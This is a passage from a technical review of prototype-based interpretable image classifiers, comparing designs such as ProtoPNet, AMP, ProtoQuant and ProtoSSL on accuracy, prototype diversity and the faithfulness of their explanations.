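A ProtoPNet prototype can cover a block of cells instead of just one, but the cells then keep a fixed arrangement. If a bird turns its head, its eye and beak move relative to each other and the block no longer matches. *Deformable ProtoPNet* (Donnelly, Barnett and Chen, 2021) lets the pieces of a prototype move separately.

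Each prototype has four or nine parts, arranged in a square, and each part has its own vector. When the network places the prototype over a position in the image, a small added function looks at the image and predicts how far each part should shift horizontally and vertically. The network compares each part with the image at its shifted position and adds up the results:

similarity = Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> · z<sub>i</sub>

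Here p<sub>i</sub> is the vector of part i, z<sub>i</sub> is the image vector at that part's shifted position, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. All the vectors have the same fixed length (one third for a prototype with nine parts), so the sum depends only on the angle between each p<sub>i</sub> and its z<sub>i</sub>, and can't exceed 1. The network tries every position for the prototype and keeps the highest sum.

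A predicted shift usually ends between cells, so the network estimates a vector there from the four neighbouring cells. Ordinary averaging would make this vector too short. Halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), whose length is 0.71. Donnelly and colleagues average the squares of the entries and then take square roots, which gives (0.71, 0.71) and a length of 1.

A reader can now see which piece of the prototype matched which piece of the bird. But pieces that can move don't necessarily belong together. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) argues that the resulting prototypes are often incoherent.

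### One example with several possible meanings

ProtoConcepts, the method in *This Looks Like Those*, displays several patches for each prototype to help people judge whether colour, texture or shape produced a match. If the patches differ in shape but are all the same shade of blue, colour probably produced the match.

The method replaces the prototype's single point in the latent space with a ball. Outside the ball, a patch's score falls with its distance from the centre, as in ProtoPNet. Every patch inside the ball gets the same score as a patch on the boundary, so the software can show any of the training patches in the ball without misrepresenting the calculation.

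Ma and colleagues change the cluster cost so that each ball contains several patches. ProtoPNet's cost counts only the closest prototype of the correct species, whereas theirs draws several prototypes, ten in one version, towards patches of each training image. A penalty on the squared radius keeps the balls small, since a very large ball would contain patches with little in common. The method skips projection and, at the end, removes any ball that contains no training patch.

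ProtoConcepts can be added to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and similar networks. It narrows down what a prototype means, but people still have to guess which shared feature matters. For example, a set of blue wing patches does not show whether the colour or the wing is important.

### Prototypes that collapse onto one part

The ten prototypes that ProtoPNet learns for a species can repeat the same feature, which is known as prototype collapse. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) gives an example in which six of the ten show nearly the same wing pattern. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) also finds that prototypes usually repeat concepts.

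ProtoPNet's training loss does little to prevent prototypes from converging on the same part. If the wing is the best clue to the species, several prototypes can move towards it, and no term in the loss rewards a prototype for covering a part that the others miss.

*This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) offers a deeper explanation based on neural collapse. Late in training, a classifier keeps reducing the differences between examples of the same class, and their vectors gather around the class average. If every patch of every cardinal had the same vector, that vector would be the best position for all ten cardinal prototypes. This is an idealised limit, at which a network couldn't tell a cardinal's beak from its wing, and real prototype networks often still show several parts. But the argument suggests why a mild penalty on similar prototypes can fail, since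 training to reduce classification error keeps pulling them together.

Jia and colleagues' method, Adaptive Manifold Prototypes (AMP), rules out complete collapse by requiring all prototypes of a class to have length 1 and to be perpendicular to one another. If the prototypes are the columns of a matrix U, the condition is

U<sup>T</sup>U = I

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The matrices that satisfy this condition form the Stiefel manifold. An ordinary training step would break the condition, so AMP moves the prototypes in a direction along the manifold and then restores their exact lengths and right angles. The total for a class is

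total = Σ<sub>k</sub> σ<sub>k</sub> × max (u<sub>k</sub> · f)²

where u<sub>k</sub> is a prototype, f is the vector of a cell, the maximum is over all cells, and σ<sub>k</sub> is a weight that can't be negative. Each training step also subtracts a small constant from every weight and sets any negative result to zero. A class therefore starts with ten prototypes but can lose those it doesn't need, and most bird images end up activating three.

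Perpendicular prototypes can still match the same part of the bird. If a cell's vector is (0.8, 0.6) and the prototypes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the squared matches are 0.64 and 0.36, which add up to 1. Turning both prototypes by 45 degrees changes the squared matches to 0.98 and 0.02, which still add up to 1. With equal weights, the total for this cell therefore doesn't favour either pair, even if only one pair corresponds to recognisable parts.

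AMP therefore adds two penalties, one for heat maps that spread over the image and another for heat maps that overlap. These are soft constraints, like those that Jia and colleagues consider too weak in earlier networks. But the perpendicularity condition seems to matter most. Jia and colleagues' consistency score, which measures how reliably a prototype matches the same body part in different images, was 76.8 for the full method. It fell to 65.0 without the perpendicularity condition, 73.2 without the spread penalty and 74.6 without the overlap penalty.

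For each prototype, AMP displays the training patch that responds most strongly to it. The prototype used in the calculation remains an abstract direction in the latent space, because replacing it with a training patch would generally destroy the right angles.

Lin and Wright's Diversity-Aware Prototype Learning (DAPL), from September 2026, uses attention to separate the prototypes. An attention head recalculates each cell's vector as a weighted average of information from all the cells, and learns which cells should get the most weight. DAPL adds ten heads after the backbone and gives each species ten prototypes, one per head. Each prototype is compared only with the output of its own head, so if the heads learn to pick out different features, the prototypes will differ too.

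However, this arrangement does not force the heads to differ. *Diverse by Design* describes it as a guarantee in the main text, but acknowledges in the appendix that prototypes on different heads can still converge on the same feature. DAPL therefore adds a penalty that is zero only when a head matches its own prototypes better than other heads' prototypes by a set margin. It also uses masks that mark which pixels belong to the bird, and penalises prototypes that respond too much to the background.

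The masks account for much of the improvement. On Lin and Wright's diversity score, which rewards prototypes for covering separate areas and being spread evenly over the body parts, ProtoPNet gets 0.152. DAPL gets 0.277 without the masks and 0.427 with them, so it is less attractive for datasets without masks. The highlighted patch may also be an unreliable indication of which pixels caused the match, because each head mixes information from the whole image into every cell.

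ProtoMask addresses this problem by limiting how much of the image can influence each prototype. A separate segmentation model divides the photograph into regions, and ProtoMask crops the image around each region and passes each crop through the backbone separately. Each crop produces one vector, which can't depend on anything outside the crop. The drawbacks are that the backbone has to run many times, with 11 crops per bird photograph in one version, and that the explanation depends on how well the segmentation model divides the image.

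### Transformers and frozen backbones

Vision transformers, an alternative to convolutional networks, cut the image into square patches, turn each patch into a vector called a token, and use attention to exchange information between the tokens. A separate class token summarises the whole image. Some early prototype networks with transformer backbones skipped projection. Ma and colleagues report that one of them, ProtoPFormer, did so because projection made it less accurate, probably because its prototypes were too far from any real patch. Without projection, showing the nearest patch is little help, since that patch can be arbitrarily far from the prototype.

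Their own network, ProtoViT, restores projection. It first subtracts the class token from each patch token to bring out what is distinctive about the patch. Each prototype consists of several smaller vectors, or sub-prototypes, which the network matches to the image one at a time:

1. It finds the sub-prototype and image patch with the smallest angle between their vectors and pairs them.
2. It removes both from consideration and rules out all patches more than a set distance from the chosen one.
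3. It repeats the search among the remaining sub-prototypes and nearby patches until every sub-prototype has a partner.

The prototype can therefore change shape, as in Deformable ProtoPNet, but its pieces stay close together and never land between patches. ProtoViT also learns an on-off switch for each sub-prototype, so a simple feature can use fewer pieces. It rescales the total to compensate for those it turns off. After main training, it removes unneeded pieces, projects the rest onto training patches and retrains the last layer.

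ProtoViT adjusts its backbone during training, as ProtoPNet does. ProtoQuant, from February 2026, freezes the backbone and trains only what comes after it. It first learns a codebook of prototypes from unlabelled images, usually about ten times as many prototypes as there are classes. During this training, it assigns each patch vector to the prototype with the most similar direction and moves that prototype closer to the patch. The codebook therefore summarises the kinds of patches that the backbone already distinguishes. ProtoQuant then learns non-negative class weights and combines the matches much as PIP-Net does.

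Freezing the backbone reduces the compute needed for training, but it also means that training can't adapt the latent space to the prototypes. If the backbone places two unlike patches close together, ProtoQuant can't move them apart. Freezing may also make the explanations more stable. On a benchmark that alters parts of an image and measures how much the prototype scores change, ProtoQuant got 6.8 with a convolutional backbone and ProtoPNet got 23.7 (lower is better). But TesNet, a prototype network that trains its backbone, got 3.4, so explanations can be stable without freezing.

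ProtoQuant's prototypes are grounded in the training data, as Janusz and colleagues say, but in a weaker sense than ProtoPNet's. The training loss pulls each prototype towards the average of the patches assigned to it, and that average may not match any single patch.

*ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, May 2026) also learns prototypes without labels but later ties each one to a real example. The researchers tested it on heart recordings (ECGs) and audio, not photographs. The ECG version trains the backbone and 1,000 prototypes together on pairs of recordings. One loss term favors similar patterns of prototype scores for recordings from the same patient and different patterns for recordings from different patients. Another keeps the prototypes apart.

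Labels come in only when someone wants to use the prototypes for a particular task. For each prototype and diagnosis, ProtoSSL calculates

association = (mean score with the diagnosis − mean score without it) / pooled standard deviation

and then solves a linear programme that gives every diagnosis 14 prototypes, uses no prototype twice and makes the sum of the associations as large as possible. After projection onto examples with the right diagnosis, a logistic regression learns the final weights.

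In the frozen version, the backbone doesn't change after the unlabelled stage, so adapting the model to a new task takes seconds and needs no graphics processor. The same prototypes can serve many tasks, whereas ProtoPNet has to learn new ones for every set of labels. Song and colleagues also offer a fine-tuned version, which trains the backbone and the assigned prototypes on the new labels before projection. This loses some of the savings in time and hardware, but the latent space suits the task better.

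The table compares the designs. "Shared" means that the design assigns the same prototype to several classes.

| Design | Decision rule | Shared? | Tied to a real training patch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Weighted sum | No | Yes, identical to one |
| ProtoPShare | Weighted sum | Yes, after merging | Yes, identical to one |
| ProtoPool | Weighted sum | Yes | Yes, identical to one |
| ProtoTree | Path through a tree | Yes | Yes, identical to one |
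| PIP-Net | Weighted sum, no negative weights | Yes | No, shows the most active patches |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | Weighted sum | No | Yes, part by part |
| ProtoConcepts | Same as the network it modifies | Depends on that network | Yes, to all patches in the ball |
| AMP | Weighted sum of squared matches | No | No, shows the most responsive patch |
| DAPL | Weighted sum | No | Yes, mostly showing the object |
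| ProtoMask | Weighted sum | No | Yes, identical to one crop's vector |
| ProtoViT | Weighted sum | No | Yes, piece by piece |
| ProtoQuant | Weighted sum, no negative weights | Yes | Only loosely, as an average of patches |
| ProtoSSL | Logistic regression | No | Yes, to a real recording or part of one |

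## Do prototype networks match the accuracy of ordinary image classifiers?

An ordinary image classifier can use every number in the backbone's final grid, but a prototype network can use only similarity scores. This restriction could lower accuracy, and papers measure the loss in ways that are easy to confuse. Most compare a prototype network with an ordinary classifier built on the same backbone. A stricter test compares it with the best black box for the dataset, whatever its backbone. Results for birds and cars may not hold for larger, more varied image collections.

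### ProtoPNet in 2019

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six backbones and trained an ordinary network on each one for comparison. All the networks learned from the same CUB photographs, cropped to the bounding box that the dataset provides for each bird. The table gives the percentage of test photographs each network classified correctly, averaged over three runs.

| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network | Difference |
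|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 | −2.1 |

ProtoPNet was more accurate than the ordinary networks on the two VGG backbones, where the ordinary networks were weakest, and less accurate on the other four. Its average accuracy over all six was 78.6%, against 79.4% for the ordinary networks, so Chen and colleagues' word "comparable" is fair for a given backbone. But the most accurate classifier was the ordinary ResNet-34, which beat the best ProtoPNet by 2.1 percentage points.

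Chen and colleagues also combined three ProtoPNets, built on VGG-19, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, by adding up their class totals. The combination reached 84.8% accuracy, 4.6 points more than the best of the three alone. Chen and colleagues judged this to be on par with specialised bird classifiers such as B-CNN, which reached 85.1% on cropped images. However, networks that make different mistakes partly correct one another when combined, whether or not they contain prototypes. A fair comparison would therefore need a combination of three ordinary networks, which this one doesn't include. The combined model also has 30 prototypes per species, or 6,000 in all, so it is harder to read than a single ProtoPNet.

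Cropping photographs to the bird also improves accuracy, but someone first has to mark where the bird is. On full photographs, single ProtoPNets reached 72.7% accuracy with VGG-19, 74.4% with DenseNet-121 and 75.7% with DenseNet-161, between 4.4 and 5.8 percentage points lower than on cropped ones. Combining the three gave 80.8%. The best result on full photographs in Chen and colleagues' comparison was 86.5%, from MA-CNN, which learns which parts of the image to examine but has no prototypes.

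Results were similar on Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models. Single ProtoPNets came within 3 percentage points of their ordinary counterparts, and three combined reached 91.4% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for B-CNN and 92.8% for MA-CNN.

### Newer designs on the same backbone

Three designs from 2026, ProtoQuant, AMP and *OPAL*, have also been compared with ordinary classifiers that use the same backbones. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) reserves five output channels for each class. The channels compete at every position in the image, and the model keeps each channel's highest value. It then predicts the class whose five values have the largest sum. The table shows some of the results, with the ordinary classifier's accuracy in brackets.

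| Design | Backbone | Birds (CUB) | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoQuant | ResNet-50 | 82.5 (84.5) | 88.2 (89.0) |
| ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 87.6 (88.4) | 92.6 (92.4) |
| ProtoQuant | DeiT-Small | 86.9 (86.9) | 91.0 (89.9) |
| AMP | ResNet-34 | 85.5 (80.0) | 91.3 (86.7) |
| AMP | ResNet-50 | 88.4 (85.1) | 92.0 (88.0) |
| AMP | DenseNet-161 | 87.8 (84.5) | 92.5 (89.0) |
| OPAL | ResNet-50 | 80.8 (72.6) | 84.3 (71.9) |
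| OPAL | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 85.6 (84.2) | 90.3 (87.8) |

Taken at face value, reported results show that prototypes now lower accuracy by at most 2 percentage points and often raise it, but the size of the gain depends heavily on how good the ordinary classifier is. Across nine backbones and five datasets, OPAL matched or beat the ordinary network in 39 of 45 comparisons, by 2.94 points on average, and never lost by more than 1 point. Its largest gain, 12.4 points, came with ResNet-50 on cars, where the ordinary network reached only 71.9%, while Janusz and colleagues got 89.0% from an ordinary ResNet-50 on the same dataset.

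The networks compared with OPAL show other signs of undertraining. The ordinary ConvNeXt-Base was less accurate than the much smaller ConvNeXt-Tiny, by 2.1 points on birds and 5.7 on cars, though a larger version of the same network is normally at least as accurate. Carretero and colleagues trained every network for 30 epochs (passes through the data) at the same learning rate, which probably didn't suit the larger ones. Their experiments are good evidence that OPAL learns better than an ordinary network under those settings, but not that it would beat a carefully tuned one.

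Whether PIP-Net appears to lose accuracy depends on the baseline. Two papers report 84.3% accuracy on birds for PIP-Net with ConvNeXt-Tiny, but they compare it with different results for an ordinary network. Carretero and colleagues use a baseline of 84.2%, so PIP-Net appears to lose nothing. Janusz and colleagues use one of 88.4%, so it appears to lose 4.1 points.

AMP's gains over its baselines are also large, and they seem to come from the rule that keeps a class's prototypes perpendicular to each other. Without that rule, AMP's accuracy on birds with ResNet-50 fell from 88.4% to 85.2%, close to the ordinary network's 85.1%. But this baseline may be weak too. Jia and colleagues got 85.1% with images of 448 by 448 pixels and a backbone pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals. Janusz and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 reached 84.5% with images of only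 224 by 224 pixels and a backbone pretrained on everyday photographs.

ProtoQuant faced the strongest baselines of the three designs, so its near-ties are the most convincing evidence that prototypes can be used with very little loss of accuracy. *DisParQ* (2026), a paper on learning part concepts without labels, reports that a rerun of ProtoQuant with DeiT-Small on cropped birds reached 87.0%, close to the original 86.9%. It also makes clear that ProtoQuant's published procedure freezes the backbone only after ordinary training has fine-tuned it for the task, so the prototypes just have to summarise features that already separate the species well. In the *DisParQ* experiments, this fine-tuning made ProtoQuant more accurate but made its prototypes correspond less well to parts of objects.

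### The best black boxes

Some black boxes are more accurate on birds and cars than a plain backbone with an ordinary last layer. Jia and colleagues also tested three classifiers designed to tell similar categories apart. The best was PMG, which trains on images cut into pieces and shuffled. With ResNet-50, PMG reached 89.2% on birds and 93.6% on cars, compared with AMP's 88.4% and 92.0%. Across four backbones, AMP was 0.3 to 0.8 points behind PMG on birds and about 1.5 points behind on cars.

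That is a small gap, but PMG dates from 2020, and the backbones in this comparison are even older. The gap to the best bird classifier possible today is probably larger. Janusz and colleagues' ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny matched AMP's best result on birds, 88.4%, without any special method for distinguishing similar categories and with a quarter as many pixels per image.

Some designs also work only with certain kinds of backbone. OPAL relies on convolutional networks preserving the layout of an image, and Carretero and colleagues acknowledge that vision transformers would need a different mechanism. If the best available backbone is a transformer, OPAL can match the accuracy of its own backbone and still be much less accurate than the transformer. ProtoQuant, by contrast, works with both convolutional networks and transformers.

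### Dogs, flowers and ImageNet

Prototype networks are well suited to classifying birds and cars. Almost every bird has a beak, a wing and a breast, and species often differ in only one such part. Carretero and colleagues list the accuracy of eight earlier designs, including ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, on five datasets. Three of the eight at least matched the ordinary network on birds, and four did on cars. None did on 120 breeds of dog or 102 kinds of flower. The losses on dogs ranged from 4.5 percentage points for PIP-Net to 26.4 for ProtoTree. ProtoTree classified only 17.5% of the flowers correctly, compared with 95.6% for the ordinary network.

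These figures need some caution because they may not all come from the same backbone. For example, ProtoPool's 85.5% on birds is listed with ConvNeXt-Tiny here but with ResNet-50 in Janusz and colleagues' comparison. Still, losses as large as those on dogs are hard to explain by the backbone alone. Good results on dogs are possible, since OPAL beat its ordinary counterpart there by 1.6 points.

ImageNet is a harder test. Its standard version has more than a million training photographs in 1,000 categories, from animals to household objects, so one set of prototypes has to cover things that have no parts in common. Janusz and colleagues count only three of the ten designs they compare as able to handle it. One is ProtoQuant, and another is InfoDisent, which also works on top of a frozen backbone. Their results were:

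| Backbone | Ordinary classifier | ProtoQuant | InfoDisent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.85 | 77.86 | 67.80 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 84.14 | 82.87 | 82.80 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.70 | 80.13 | 79.20 |

ProtoQuant lost 3 percentage points of accuracy with ResNet-50, 1.3 with ConvNeXt-Large and 0.6 with the transformer ViT-B/16. For the transformer comparison, Janusz and colleagues retrained the ordinary model to average its patch vectors, as ProtoQuant does. The loss would be slightly larger against the usual version, which classifies from the class token and reaches 81.07%. On ImageNet, a loss of 1 point means 500 more errors among the 50,000 photographs that researchers normally use for testing.

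In a survey of 53 papers from 2019 to 2025, Elhadri and colleagues call the predictive performance of part-prototype networks "non-competitive" and make improving it the first of their five research directions. They attribute the problem partly to the architecture. A network that keeps only the best match for each prototype doesn't record how often a feature occurs or how the matched parts are arranged. It also has a fixed number of prototypes, usually of a fixed size. Elhadri and colleagues suggest taking prototypes from several layers of the backbone, to capture colours and simple shapes as well as whole parts, and using graph networks to represent how the parts relate. Training is also difficult because it often has several stages and many settings that need careful tuning.

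The 2026 results suggest that "non-competitive" is too harsh a judgement of prototype networks on birds and cars when the backbone is fixed. It still fits most designs on more varied images, where few have been shown to work and even ProtoQuant loses accuracy with every backbone tested.

### What else moves the numbers

The same design on the same backbone can get very different results in different laboratories. ProtoPNet with DenseNet-161 reached 80.1% accuracy on birds in the original paper, 76.1% when Lin and Wright trained it, and 83.3% when Jia and colleagues trained it on larger images. This 7-point range is wider than most differences between designs.

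Some claims of progress are hard to judge. Lin and Wright's design, DAPL, reached 81.7% accuracy, a clear improvement on the ProtoPNet they trained themselves. But they report no ordinary network for comparison, and the ordinary DenseNet-161 in Chen and colleagues' table had reached 82.2% seven years earlier.

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) ran the same tests on ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, using CUB, Stanford Cars and two collections of animal photographs. They write that black boxes typically outperform other models at tasks such as image classification, and that building truly interpretable models of comparable accuracy remains an unsolved problem.

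Pretraining data has a particularly large effect on accuracy for birds. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, moving from ResNet-34 to ResNet-50 raised the ordinary network's accuracy by 5.1 points on birds but only 1.3 on cars. The ResNet-50 used for birds was pretrained on iNaturalist, while the one used for cars was pretrained on ImageNet, as was ResNet-34. Most of the extra improvement on birds therefore probably came from iNaturalist's nature photographs rather than the larger backbone. Comparing a new prototype network that had such pretraining with an older one that lacked it would measure the effect of the pretraining data as much as that of the prototype design.

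Adding prototypes improves accuracy only up to a point. With one prototype per class, OPAL was 1.04 points less accurate than the ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny, averaged over five datasets. With three, five or ten, it was 1.25 points more accurate on average. For ProtoQuant on birds, increasing the codebook from 4,000 to 128,000 prototypes barely changed accuracy (87.7% and 87.4%).

The number of prototypes each class can use affects ProtoQuant's accuracy much more. Janusz and colleagues kept only the ten most heavily weighted prototypes for each species, a number a person could plausibly read, and accuracy dropped from 87.8% to 67.2%. Further training after this pruning brought it back to 86.1%, which is 2.3 points below the ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny. The near-tie in the earlier table is for the unpruned model, which is 0.6 points below ConvNeXt-Tiny but gives longer explanations.

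### Medicine and sound

Researchers often cite hospitals as a reason to build interpretable networks, and prototypes can represent medical signals, not only photographs. Song and colleagues tested ProtoSSL, which learns its prototypes without labels, on six collections of heart recordings, each with between 4 and 71 diagnoses or outcomes to predict. After fine-tuning, its average AUC ranged from 0.813 to 0.966, depending on the collection. On all six, it beat a prototype network trained from scratch, by between 0.004 and 0.025. The frozen version, used without fine-tuning, beat that network on two collections and lost on four, by at most 0.019.

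The pretraining helps most when labels are scarce. On two of the collections, fine-tuned ProtoSSL needed only about 4,000 labelled recordings to match a prototype network that was pretrained with labels and then trained on more than 64,000. These comparisons are all among prototype networks, so they don't show how much accuracy a cardiologist would give up by choosing one over a black box.

The results for sound were more mixed. On UrbanSound8K, a collection of ten kinds of city noise, fine-tuned ProtoSSL classified 82.0% of the clips correctly, compared with 75.6% for a prototype network trained from scratch. A version pretrained with labels did better, at 84.0%, probably because many of those labels also described city noises. Training from scratch worked best for recognising four emotions from speech, with 60.6% accuracy compared with 59.1% for ProtoSSL.

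*From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (Vasilakakis and Iakovidis, 2026) compares prototypes with black-box models on images from inside the digestive tract. A frozen vision transformer divides each image into 196 patches and represents each patch as a vector. The method groups the vectors of normal and abnormal tissue into clusters and uses the centre of each cluster as a prototype. It rates a patch's similarity to each prototype as low, medium or high, then applies readable if-then rules to decide whether the patch is abnormal. It classifies the image as abnormal if at least half of its patches are.

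The black boxes, a support vector machine and a linear classifier, used the same frozen features and vote among patches as the rules. When the transformer was trained on five million images of the digestive tract, the rules came within a few hundredths of the black boxes' AUC. On Kvasir-v2, one of the two classification datasets, the rules' AUC was about 0.99. The gap was wider when the transformer was trained on ImageNet. This suggests that prototypes reduce accuracy least when the backbone already separates the categories well, which fits ProtoQuant's results on birds. The test didn't include a network fine-tuned end to end on the medical images, which might have beaten all of these methods.

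IAIA-BL, a prototype network for breast lesions, compares regions of a mammogram with stored patterns and adds up the evidence much as ProtoPNet does. Mammography poses an extra difficulty because mammograms contain millions of pixels, while Elhadri and colleagues point out that the usual backbones were trained on images of 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking a scan to that size can erase the small details on which a diagnosis depends.

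*Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found 486 studies that use prototypes in medical imaging. The number published per year rose from 42 in 2023 to 129 in 2025. Many use prototypes to cope with a shortage of labelled scans, not to explain anything. The paper analysed 101 of the studies in depth, chosen mainly for new methods or less common tasks. Only 26 of these offer explanations based on parts or past cases, and only four test whether the explanations are faithful.

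## Do people and prototype networks see the same similarities?

Anyone can check the sums on a prototype network's scoring sheet, but the scores may mean little to the reader, because two patches can be close in the latent space without looking similar to a person.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that ProtoPNet needs to score two patches as similar if and only if they look similar to a person. They reason that pointing to a resemblance explains a decision only if the network matches the parts for the same reasons a person would. Otherwise the reader would have to interpret the latent vectors.

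This standard is strict, because a single counterexample in either direction refutes the equivalence. A few odd matches would do little harm in practice, so it matters how often and under what conditions the equivalence fails.

### A head on the stomach

Hoffmann and colleagues first tested whether patches that the network scores as similar must look similar to a person. They trained ProtoPNets on CUB with three backbones and took photographs in which, for example, a prototype of a bird's head correctly matched the head. They then searched for small changes to the pixels that would maximise

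mean similarity at a new location − mean similarity at the original location

No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice. After 40 steps of this search, the head prototype matched the bird's stomach. In one example, the stomach scored higher than the real head had.

Hoffmann and colleagues measured how often this works by trying to move the five best-matching prototypes in each of 200 correctly classified photographs. At least one of the five moved in 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and in 93.0% with ResNet-34. The predictions in their examples stayed correct, so an explanation can become absurd without the answer changing. This is possible because ProtoPNet keeps only each prototype's best score, wherever in the image it occurs.

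Carefully designed noise, which ordinary photographs don't contain, can mislead most neural networks. The usual defence is to include such noise in training. This reduced the noise's success rate to 34.0% and 27.0% for the two networks, but their accuracy on normal photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%.

The second experiment tested the other direction, with a more realistic disturbance. JPEG compression saves space by discarding fine detail, which leaves faint traces in the picture. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 species at random, compressed all photographs of those species to 20% quality and left the rest unchanged. They then trained new ProtoPNets on the mixture. A dataset might end up with such a mixture if someone collected photographs of different species from different sources.

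A person could hardly see the difference between a compressed test photograph and the original. But in the examples, replacing the compressed version with the original sharply lowered the score of the best-matching prototype, and other prototypes ranked highest instead. With ResNet-34, accuracy fell from 82.1% on the partly compressed test set to 46.1% on the original one. Only half of the species had different pictures in the two sets, so accuracy on that half must have fallen by about 72 percentage points.

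The network had learned to use compression to help identify the species, but its scoring sheet would still show a wing next to a wing. A hospital could have the same problem if most of its scans of one disease came from one machine, and a strange match would be harder to spot in a scan than in a photograph of a bird. Randomly compressing training photographs of all species made the scores much steadier, and accuracy on compressed and original photographs then differed by less than 2 points. This remedy is easy to apply, but it only works for disturbances the designer has thought of.

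### Colour, shape or texture?

People can also misread a match that looks perfectly reasonable, because they can't tell whether colour, shape or texture produced it. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, tried to find out by changing one visual property at a time. They made five altered copies of each photograph, with different hues, lower saturation, lower contrast, warped shapes or smoothed texture. The importance of a property for one match is

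importance = g − ĝ

where g is the prototype's similarity score on the original photograph and ĝ is its score at the same place on the altered copy. If changing the hue lowers a score from 5 to 3, hue has an importance of 2.

To describe a prototype in general, they average this difference over all training photographs:

overall importance = Σ<sub>k</sub> g<sub>k</sub>(g<sub>k</sub> − ĝ<sub>k</sub>) / Σ<sub>k</sub> g<sub>k</sub>

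Here k indexes the photographs. Each photograph counts in proportion to its original score, because a photograph that doesn't contain the prototype scores low before and after the change, whether or not the property matters.

The results corrected some natural misreadings of the prototypes. One ProtoPNet prototype showed webbed feet, but hue mattered much more than shape, and its best matches in other species were red feet. Another seemed to represent a red eye, but its best matches included birds with black eyes. The matches shared a pattern of dark and light stripes around the eye.

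Nauta and colleagues did not test these labels on people. They argue that users can't say which properties matter to a network, since the labels are meant to explain the network's perception, not human perception. That is a good reason not to treat users' opinions as the correct answer, but an experiment could still have tested whether the labels help people predict which new patches will score highly. The labels are also post-hoc explanations. The alterations overlap somewhat, since smoothing the texture can slightly change a shape.

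In *LucidPPN*, Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024) object that a label such as "colour is important" doesn't specify which colour. Their network separates colour from the other properties before making any comparison. One branch receives a greyscale photograph, so it can use only shape, texture and brightness. The other receives the colour photograph shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels and processes each pixel separately, so it can't detect shapes. At each position the network multiplies the two branches' scores, which lie between 0 and 1. A head with the right shape but the wrong colour might score 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the reader can see that the colour score was low. The network also learns its prototypes in a fixed order of body parts, so a reader can compare one species' head with another's.

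Separating colour from shape and texture makes LucidPPN less sensitive to changes in hue. When Pach and colleagues randomly changed the hues of bird photographs, PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.0%, while LucidPPN's fell from 81.9% to 71.7%. The greyscale branch stayed at 80.3%, so colour contributes little to LucidPPN's accuracy on normal photographs. LucidPPN still does not separate shape from texture.

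Pach and colleagues also tested LucidPPN on people. Sixty online workers, half using LucidPPN and half PIP-Net, saw the evidence for a network's two most likely species, without the numerical scores, and had to say which one the network had chosen. They were right 67.9% of the time with LucidPPN and 60.0% with PIP-Net, where guessing would give 50%. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), and the test used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly.

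Another reply is to show several patches for each prototype, as ProtoConcepts does. Pach and colleagues object that each extra patch still combines colour, shape and texture. They modelled their user study partly on one that Ma and colleagues ran for ProtoConcepts.

### Evidence from outside the patch

A reader also needs to know which pixels produced a match. Wolf and colleagues' small counterexample shows that enlarging ProtoPNet's 7 by 7 grid of scores can highlight the wrong pixels. Each cell in the grid depends on an area of the image called its receptive field. After n layers of 3 by 3 filters, this area is a square 2n + 1 pixels wide, so it is 3 pixels wide after one layer and 5 after two. It grows much faster when filters move more than one pixel at a time.

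Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, calculated that in most backbones used for prototype networks, the average receptive field is the entire photograph. The smallest average, for VGG-19, is about 70% of the photograph. A rectangle around the brightest 5% of the heat map therefore leaves out most of the pixels that could have affected the score. Smoothly enlarging the heat map makes it more misleading, because it then looks as if someone has measured the importance of every pixel.

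Carmichael and colleagues' own network, PixPNet, uses backbones with restricted receptive fields. An algorithm traces each cell back through the layers to find exactly which pixels it depends on, and PixPNet displays that region as the prototype or the match. It builds its heat maps from the same regions instead of enlarging the grid. They report accuracy competitive with other prototype networks and better results on automatic measures of interpretability. The displayed region always contains everything the network used, but it doesn't show which pixels inside it mattered.

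A large receptive field shows only that distant pixels could affect a match. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) measured how much distant pixels do affect matches in networks with transformer backbones, where attention mixes information from the whole image. In one test, they painted over the region highlighted by an explanation with the average colour and checked how much of its evidence remained. In another, they passed each highlighted region through the backbone by itself, first with the trained network unchanged and then after retraining its last layers for this purpose. The table gives the results on birds as percentages. IsoPartFormer is their own design, and its first figure comes from a version that lets the parts exchange information.

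| Design | Normal accuracy | Regions alone | Regions alone, retrained | Evidence left after painting over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 | 83.7 |
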